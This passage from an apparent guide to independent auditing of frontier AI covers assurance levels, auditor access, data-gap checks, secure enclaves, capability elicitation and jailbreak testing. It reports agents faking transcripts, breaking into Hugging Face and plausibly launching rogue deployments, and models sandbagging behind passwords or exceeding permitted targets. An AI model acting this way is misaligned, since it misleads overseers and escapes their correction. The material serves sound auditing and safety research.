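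| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some view of models' internals; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | The samples are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
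| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws, and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The level describes how certain the auditor's conclusions are, so a company can do badly at any level. An auditor with years of access might conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are terrible. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-step rating that combines access with performance. The lowest grade means the auditor had inadequate access, and the top two require both adequate access and good compliance. A single grade is easier for a customer to use, but it treats all adequate access alike, whether the auditor stayed for three weeks or three years.

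At AAL-1, an auditor of the biology model might conclude, "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the model gives usable help with these steps." The auditor would probably notice a glaring failure, such as a filter that doesn't work. But the auditor could miss knowledge that takes skill to draw out of the model, and would have little idea whether the company follows its own documents. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions would not call this an audit. They include AAL-1 because it is still better than relying on the company's word alone, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

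At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For the biology model, that means rerunning some of the company's tests, confirming that customers get the version the company tested, and checking whether staff followed the release rules. This should expose sloppy work and selective reporting, but probably not a determined effort to hide a training run. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could make a reasonable attempt to check all six claims in the worked example, because an auditor at AAL-1 sees little of how the company protects its weights or made its past decisions.

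At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default. Several auditors stay for years, review major decisions as the company makes them, and get automatic alerts when a model changes. Someone other than the company has to pay them. The auditors might conclude that the company has done no secret training runs above a certain size. But Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

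AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that person. Several teams, working independently of one another, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, try to fool their own monitoring equipment, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could then conclude that a company had kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to evade them. Governments would probably have to take part, and AAL-4 might be used mainly for agreements between rival states.

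Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company could probably satisfy the White House accord with AAL-1 or less.

### Are the two highest levels feasible yet?

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, for three reasons. First, small actions can have large effects. Someone could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor would have to show that nobody had. Second, auditors often most need the information that companies most need to keep secret. Third, a conclusion can become outdated almost immediately, so auditors need constant monitoring that the industry has not yet built.

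There has been progress since. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to undermine their developers during training, testing and internal use. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors as a low-tech way to monitor continuously, so these projects address one of the main obstacles.

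They still fall well short of AAL-3. Apollo Research has agreed to limits on its access, and four months is much shorter than a multi-year audit. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic properly, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Six people could examine a few important systems closely, but they could not cover a whole frontier developer. The point about authority is hard to answer, because an AAL-3 auditor has to be able to examine anything, including what the company would rather keep private.

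Another project addressed the need for secrecy in audits. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. In August AVERI published a report on a test in which it could not see Google's weights and Google could not see AVERI's questions. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the weights and questions were encrypted and sent to a secure area of Google's hardware, after the two sides had approved the code that would run there. Earlier trials of this kind had used only small models that were not in commercial use. This one used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is a commercial product but is also small and far from Google's best model.

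The test showed that a company and an evaluator can get a result while keeping secrets from each other. It did not address whether the company has other models that the evaluator doesn't know about, which is the harder problem for both AAL-3 and AAL-4. A limited trial of AAL-3 now looks realistic, but a full AAL-3 audit by early 2027 looks very unlikely, and there has been little progress so far toward AAL-4.

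### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, in its 2025 report, gives outside assessors a smaller role. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning tests or reviewing the reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The Forum expressly excludes broader auditing and checks on legal compliance. It also wants assessors to get only the information they need and companies to protect their model weights and training data.

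The Forum has some good reasons. Few organisations can do this work well, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Each additional person with access to the weights could leak them. A company's own staff usually know its systems best, and rerunning all of their tests would take a lot of time and computing power. For a model that is far from a dangerous threshold, the Forum suggests that a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough.

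Brundage and colleagues also worry about leaks, but would guard against them with secure rooms, vetting and confidentiality agreements. They want a wider scope because companies have a financial interest in releasing their models, and because an outsider who sees only what a company selects can't tell what is missing. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

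The two views agree on much of how to test a model. An AAL-2 audit also includes rerunning the developer's tests and reviewing its reasoning. The two views differ most over who decides when a deeper check is necessary. Under the Forum's approach, the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they check, based on what it expects to be most useful. Suppose its biology test is badly designed and gives a dangerous model a low score. The developer would conclude that the model is far from the threshold and might ask for only a light check, or none, so the mistake could go unnoticed. An outside audit on a fixed schedule would be more likely to catch it.

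Developers have since moved towards the wider view. By September 2026, according to GovAI, chief executives of frontier companies had committed to giving independent evaluators access to their internal systems, staff and documents. That goes well beyond what the Forum described a year earlier, although the companies can still decide how much access to give.

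## Getting access to models, data and records

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the developer lets them see and do. Someone who can only type questions into the biology model may learn that it refuses to answer, but not why, or what it would answer if an engineer removed the filters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the kinds of access an auditor can have and the tests each one allows.

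### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

With **black-box access**, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and study the outputs. Only this kind of testing shows how the finished product behaves. For example, a filter that sounds excellent in the company's documents may miss questions written in Welsh, and the auditor has to send requests to the live product to discover this.

The drawback is that the auditor can't examine the product's parts separately. If the biology model refuses a request, the refusal might come from the model itself or from a separate filter in front of it. This matters if someone steals the weights, because they don't include the filter. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who learns the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying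 flaw.

**White-box access** lets the auditor examine and change the model's internals. These include its weights, activations (the numbers it computes while working on a request) and gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which can bring out knowledge that the model has but doesn't reveal in its answers. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A biology model that refuses every question an auditor thinks of could therefore still give harmful answers after fine-tuning.

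Gradients help the auditor find inputs that break the safeguards. Many of these inputs look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to try them. The weakness matters even if outsiders can't see the model's gradients or weights, because attackers can work out such inputs on freely available models and then try them elsewhere. This has succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to users by echoing their politics. Conversations with the chatbot yield only examples of its behavior. If the auditor found that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, the chatbot could hardly be tailoring its answers to their politics. But Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading internals are imperfect, so an auditor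 who finds nothing may just have used the wrong tool.

**Outside-the-box access** lets auditors examine material other than the model itself, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. They can use it to find faults in how the company built or tested the model. For example, an auditor may find the questions from a safety test in the training data, which would make a good score on that test very weak evidence that the model is safe.

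One intermediate arrangement, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, lets the auditor run any test on the model's internals through a remote connection but not copy the weights. People use these labels loosely. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A contract should therefore list each permission separately, because two people could agree to "white-box access" and mean different things by it.

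### What each kind of information can prove

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, are warier of asking for everything. They consider four things an auditor might see, using the example of a system that helps employers choose whom to hire:

- **The training data** shows whether the company cleaned and balanced it. It can't show whether the system discriminates, because the same data can produce a fair system or an unfair one.
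- **The training procedure** includes what the developers told the system to aim for. An auditor can use it to spot mistakes and sometimes to explain bad behaviour, but very different models can come out of the same procedure. It also exposes the most trade secrets.
- **The untrained model** is the structure before any learning. Twitter published something close to this for its recommendation system, and readers learned that half of each user's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow. It says little about how the trained system will behave.
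- **The trained model** is the only one of the four that an auditor can test directly.

An auditor with access to all four could rebuild the system, which is what developers fear. Cen and colleagues conclude that black-box access to the trained model is often more than enough, much as a crash test can show that a car is safe without anyone taking the engine apart. They would also give auditors limited, carefully chosen access to the rest.

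This conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two groups mostly have different questions in mind. Bias in hiring shows up in averages, so an auditor who sends in 2,000 CVs with men's names and 2,000 otherwise identical ones with women's names would usually detect a gap of five percentage points in the selection rate. Testing for misuse means looking for the worst case, because an attacker needs only one request that works and will search for it. The gravest risks from frontier models are of this kind, so the case for deeper access to them is much stronger.

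*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) offers a way to decide how much access an auditor needs beyond black-box access, which it treats as the minimum. It frames an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor asks whether the evidence could distinguish between two possibilities. In the biology example, the model might lack the dangerous knowledge, or it might have the knowledge and refuse to share it. The refusals would look the same in both cases, so another ten thousand questions may not show which is true, but fine-tuning the model could. An auditor who can explain this to the company has a much better argument for deeper access than one who simply asks to see more.

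### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Until January 2026, most outside evaluators had little more than black-box access. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies rarely let testers start more than a few weeks before launch, and often gave them only days. Some evaluators saw a version with fewer safeguards or part of the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. They rarely or never received training data, the model's internals or even basic documents on how the company trained the model.

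Some companies also allowed evaluators very few queries, updated the model halfway through a test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. These changes can leave evaluators unsure which model produced their results.

System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, seldom give enough detail to judge an outside test. Many mention testers without naming them. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of Gemini 3, but readers can't tell from a name what access the tester had.

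METR's reports are more informative. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, much of the evidence was already in the public version. For the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR (2026) a fuller version and other non-public evidence. Even with this kind of access, a reviewer may have only summaries of some evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's case rested substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. Anthropic's report only summarised the results, though METR had seen some of the underlying material through other work with the company.

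The four companies in METR's spring 2026 pilot went further, giving METR access to their best internal models, raw chains of thought, and information on how staff used and monitored the models. The main finding of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. An outsider could not have reached that conclusion using only the companies' public products.

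The most detailed account of access concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

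METR's first visit to OpenAI lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one. After METR questioned how OpenAI had put the datasets together, the company invited the team back, and then invited them a second time to supply a more complete set. This is a good argument for letting auditors return, since two days was long enough to notice that data was missing but not to get it.

### Requesting data and checking for gaps

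An auditor can request each kind of data separately and run a separate test of whether it is complete, usually by comparing two independent records.

| Data | What to ask for | How to test that it is complete | What a gap or refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, filtering rules, and the right to search the full set | Compare its size with the amount recorded in the training run; look for passages the model can recite | The auditor can't confirm that the company removed dangerous material or test questions |
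| Training code | Code and settings for every stage, including what the company rewarded | Rerun a small stage and compare the result with the saved model | The auditor can't say what behaviour training encouraged |
| Saved model versions | Versions from before and after safety training, and all those in use | Match the files to training logs and release records | An unlisted version may be running, and the auditor can't trace when a fault appeared |
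| Usage logs | A random sample that the auditor picks, including internal use | Compare totals with billing records; send some unusual requests from an ordinary account and look for them later | "We have seen no misuse" has little support |
| Compute records | Chips owned and rented, and the jobs that ran on them | Add up the jobs and compare them with the chips' total running time | The company may have trained or run something it didn't declare |
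| Internal test results | Every run, including abandoned ones, with questions and raw outputs | Look in the compute records for test runs without a report | The company may have kept only the good results |
| Incident files | Every incident and near miss, and the rule for what counts as one | Check whether the files include incidents that outsiders reported | Staff don't report reliably, or someone has removed entries |
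| Staff interviews | A free choice of people, including some who have left, with no manager present | Pick names from the organisation chart, then ask each person whom else to see | Written procedures remain untested |

Selective reporting of test results is a familiar problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a frontier developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. Each score may have been genuine, but the highest of 27 tends to overstate how good the model is.

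Auditors can check compute records by comparing the chip-hours a company had available with the chip-hours its declared jobs used. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs add up to 6.5 million, then 700,000 are unaccounted for. Some chips will have been idle or under repair. But if each chip could sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the missing hours would allow about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. That is too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but far more than anyone needs to fine-tune an existing model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Compute records can therefore help to rule out a large secret training run, but not a small, dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is difficult to do well, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels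 to take much of it on trust.

An auditor can estimate how many incidents are missing from a company's incident file by checking it against incidents reported by outsiders. If users and outside researchers have reported 20 incidents and the file contains 15 of them, it contains roughly three-quarters of all incidents. If the file lists 90, the true number is then probably around 120. It may well be higher, because staff are more likely to record an incident that outsiders already know about.

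Logs of AI agents need particular care because the agents may have tampered with them, so even an honest company could hand over a false log. In the Hugging Face case, agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. An auditor should compare transcripts with a record that the agent couldn't access, such as the network traffic.

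If a company refuses a request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as accounting standards allow, with arbitration for disputes. In accounting, an auditor who can't get enough evidence may qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Likewise, if an AI company refuses to hand over training code, the auditor should mark the related claims as unverified and lower the assurance level if they are important, but shouldn't conclude that the code is bad. The auditor should also consider how much the request would burden the company, which has obvious reasons to protect its training code but very few for refusing to let an auditor choose which release records to read.

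### Objections from developers, and some answers

Developers' main worry is **theft of the weights**. Casper and colleagues suggest hosting auditors in a secure room at the company. Auditors can examine the model there on the company's machines and leave with only their notes. Casper and colleagues also point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Banning copies of the weights is not enough, because someone could reconstruct them from certain other outputs, such as the weights multiplied by the activations. A small subset of the weights is probably harmless, though. The company therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and a neutral party has to settle disputes.

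A secure room also has a drawback for the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored company devices, but they also want to stop the company from watching the tests, since the company could then train the model to pass them. These aims conflict because a laptop that records everything to prevent leaks will also record the auditor's questions.

The usual way to protect **trade secrets** is staged disclosure. The auditor starts with a summary, then asks for a sample, and goes to the full records only if it has questions about the sample. One or two members of the team can read the most sensitive documents on site and tell the rest only what they concluded. Companies already do this in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a competitor's confidential files and stays out of decisions that could exploit them. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors are the biggest danger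 to trade secrets, because developers regularly recruit one another's researchers, who take what they know with them.

**Users' privacy** is a serious objection to handing over chat logs, and remote queries can often meet it. Strahm describes how they work in *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities*. The company keeps the real data on its own server and gives the auditor mock data in the same format. The auditor writes a query using the mock data, the company approves it, and the server runs it on the real data and returns only the answer. An auditor could learn, without reading any conversations, that 312 users asked about growing a certain pathogen. But narrow questions can still expose people. If one query shows that 41 users at a hospital asked about the pathogen, and a second query that leaves out one doctor shows 40, the auditor knows that the doctor asked about it. The server should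 refuse to answer questions about very small groups. The auditor also still needs the tests in the table to know that the server holds all the data.

**Legal privilege** protects confidential advice from a company's lawyers, and in the United States a company can lose the protection by showing the advice to an outsider. An auditor can usually manage without the advice because the underlying facts aren't protected. The auditor can still ask for the test results that the lawyer discussed and interview the engineers who produced them. The company should also list what it withheld, with the date, author and general subject of each document. If the list includes most of the safety team's emails, the company may be copying in lawyers to keep the emails secret.

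### Confidential computing

When an auditor queries a model remotely, the company still receives the auditor's questions and may train on them by accident, even if it has promised not to. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Confidential computing is meant to protect both parties by putting the model and the questions in a computer that neither can look inside.

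It relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The key stays in the hardware, so even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the enclave's contents. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the signature. Each party compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to, and sends its secrets only if the two match.

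OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe these steps:

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server and the institute put biology questions on another. Each also supplied a made-up imitation of its material.
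2. The team set up an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an Nvidia H100 chip.
3. A researcher wrote the test using the imitations, and submitted the code with rules on how it could use the real material and who would see the result.
4. Both organisations read the code and signed it. They could check the enclave's fingerprint through services run by Microsoft and Nvidia.
5. The servers sent the model and questions to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave ran the test and sent the result to the researcher, and then the team shut it down.

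The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The pilot did not protect any real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, an old one that anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the pilot therefore missed the central milestone. The researcher could see the model's whole structure, which a company would normally want to hide. The researcher also only sent the model questions, so the pilot didn't show that an auditor could study a model's internals this way. Finally, the pilot used a single enclave, whereas a frontier model needs many chips, and the timing of messages between them might reveal information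 about the model.

Google's later test with AVERI used a commercial model and unreleased questions, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this approach as an improvement on contracts and promises not to log the questions. But AVERI still had to trust Google, which left its questions less well protected than Google's weights. An enclave keeps secrets only if the software inside doesn't send them out. OpenMined's solution lets a company hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that can't transmit data. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, rewriting Gemini's software to meet that rule was too much work, so nobody outside Google could check all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the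 attestation, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud.

The attestation also covers the software but doesn't by itself prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. The developer would have to provide a fingerprint of the weights in its live product, and the auditor would need some way to check it.

Enclaves can also have ordinary bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a system that WhatsApp built on AMD and Nvidia enclaves to process private messages. Eight were serious enough that attackers might have got round the privacy protections. An auditor who relies on an enclave should find out who has tested it.

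Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets that a government such as China's or America's might try hard to steal. That seems about right for commercial models, since the alternative is trusting a contract. Harack also thinks companies could use the 2024 method at scale today, which is harder to accept. Enclaves slow the computing by less than 5%, but Trask, Messing and colleagues found that the legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, and they have not yet run the method across many machines. For now, the method suits a fixed set of secret questions much better than an open-ended investigation, in which the auditor may want to change the test every hour.

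### Access by contract and access by law

In 2025 and 2026, developers gave evaluators nearly all their access voluntarily, even the UK AI Security Institute. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States that got access to assess it, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Other governments had to rely on what those with access chose to tell them.

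Voluntary access can be quick and surprisingly extensive. By 2026, four companies had voluntarily shared their models' raw chains of thought, which a legislator drafting a law in 2023 would probably not have thought to demand. OpenAI gave METR access while OpenAI's own investigation was still going on. A company that wants an audit to succeed will also explain its records, which can save weeks.

But the company can decide not to do it again. METR stood by the findings from its work at OpenAI, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced judgement calls in drafting and editing. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get, by law if necessary. METR has called for outsiders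 to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

A great advantage of legal powers, such as the European Commission's right to demand access to a model, is that a company can't withdraw access after a critical report. They also apply to companies that would never volunteer access. They work less well when a company cooperates as little as it can. It might send a million unsorted pages, claim legal privilege over the useful ones, and challenge the request in court while the model stays on sale. The regulator may also lack staff who understand the source code it has the right to read.

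Ideally, a law would probably guarantee minimum access and a contract would settle the details. Until such a law exists, auditors have to get the minimum into the contract. The most useful terms would let the auditor choose the samples and the interviewees, and come back for more if the data proves incomplete. The company should promise to give notice before it changes the model during a test, not to train on the auditor's questions, and to answer requests by a fixed date. A neutral mediator should settle disputes about access within days, and the company should not be able to end the audit because it dislikes a finding.

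## Testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold

Once an auditor has access to the biology model, they have to test how much it could help an attacker with its safeguards off, and how hard the safeguards are to bypass when they are on. Both tests follow much the same steps.

| Step | Common failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the exact version | The company changes the model or its filters during the test | A fixed set of questions, repeated daily, starts getting different scores |
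| State the threshold | The tester decides what counts as dangerous after seeing the scores | The threshold has no date, or sits just above the latest result |
| Choose the tasks | The model met the tasks in training, or they are too easy | Scores drop on newly written tasks, or several models get full marks |
| Draw out the model's full ability | The tester gives the model too little time or too few tools | The score is still rising when the budget runs out |
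| Attack the safeguards | The attackers are unskilled or stop too soon | The report counts prompts but leaves out hours, cost and skill |
| Measure | Cheating inflates the score, or a bug lowers it | Transcripts contain answers without any work, or crashes marked as failures |
| Have someone repeat the result | Only one team can get it | A second team gets a different score and nobody can explain why |

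### Version, threshold and tasks

A model name like "GPT-6.2 Astra" doesn't fully identify what someone tested, so the tester should also record the filters, the tools and how long the model had to reason. Testing two versions side by side also helps. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version.

Thresholds often sound more precise than they are. In September OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi says this means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. A tester still has to decide which systems count as hardened, how many flaws the model must find, and how much it may spend. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set these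 measures themselves rather than only confirm a result on a test the company chose.

Test tasks also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. Because training data may have included information about old flaws, OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. And since no model can score above 100%, the original test can't show how much more dangerous the next model is.

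### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may score low on a dangerous task only because the tester didn't try hard enough. Testers therefore give the model better instructions, more tools and more time, a process called elicitation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also switches off the developers' cyber filters and connects the model to the open internet, which a human attacker would have. AISI described this set-up after agents in one such test in July 2026 took action against real people and organisations.

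AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published the same month, reports how frontier models scored with different budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of AISI's own narrow hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. On two public sets of software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

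Raising the token budget had a larger effect on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. Long tasks use more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

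More computing doesn't always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) suggests reporting a plain score where extra spending barely changes the result, and a measure that accounts for spending where the change is large. An auditor of the biology model should at least disclose whether the score was still rising when testing stopped.

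### Models that underperform on purpose

Elicitation works less well if a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that sandbags in a test of dangerous abilities might get weaker safeguards than it needs. A dishonest developer could also train a model to sandbag.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models. Two of them, built from the freely available Llama-3.3-70B, sandbagged on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and study the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly,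 flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers and missing one of the real ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get on average.

The training was still useful. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Some honest models improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to know why its score rose. If the contract allows fine-tuning, the auditor can train the model briefly and report the higher score. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that holds back because of goals it picked up in training. They also tested too few models to estimate how often the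 method would work.

An easier check comes from clinical psychology. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who is guessing gets about 25 right and rarely fewer than 18. A score of 10 suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models that were told to do badly. The check missed them because they favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. A score far below chance is still a strong warning, but a score near chance doesn't rule out deliberate failure. The check also doesn't help find hidden loyalties, because these needn't lower any score.

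### Attacking the safeguards

To test safeguards, an auditor needs skilled people to try to break them. These testers mostly look for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets accurate, harmful information out of a model across all the exchanges a real attack would need. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, distinguishes this from getting a model to say one toxic thing. Testers can measure a safeguard by the time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

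AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though some now take much more work to find. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. But in February 2026 AISI introduced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the time experts need to find a jailbreak will become a less reliable measure of a model's safety.

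Protection also varies greatly between companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. A terrorist group could afford even that, and an attacker can pick the least protected model that is capable enough for the job. More capable models won't necessarily be safer. In the data Davies presented, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

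The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security firm Gray Swan, gives newer estimates of the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts at 1.4% each would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. A company may ban the account long before the 50th attempt, so auditors should test account bans as well as the model's refusals.

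A safeguard can also fail soon after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it because a jailbreak gave users access to its hacking abilities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The model returned on 1 July after a fix, four weeks before FAR.AI published its good result. If an audit report identified the model only as "Fable 5", readers would not know whether it described the safeguards before or after the fix.

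### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers send the biology model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. How high could its true failure rate still be?

Call the failure rate *p*, and assume that each request is an independent, random draw from the requests that matter. The chance that the model refuses one request is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it refuses all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

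(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore −*np* ≈ −3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If users send 10 million such requests, there could be up to 30,000 failures. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so they would then need about 4.7 million trials in total.

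The rule is a good reason to distrust a 0% result reported without the number of cases tested. For example, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but if the test had 100 cases, the true rate for GPT-6 Astra could still be 3%.

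In practice, another AI model has to mark the 3 million answers. If it catches only 80% of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*.

**Related prompts** weaken the bound much more. Testers often write a few questions and then rephrase them. If the 1,000 requests are really 50 questions in 20 versions each, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the testers have only 50 independent trials and the bound rises to about 6%, 20 times higher. Usually the results for different versions are only partly correlated. Statisticians then estimate the number of independent trials by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 20 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 requests are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the bound is about 3%. AISI has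 released a statistical tool, HiBayES, that accounts for such grouping.

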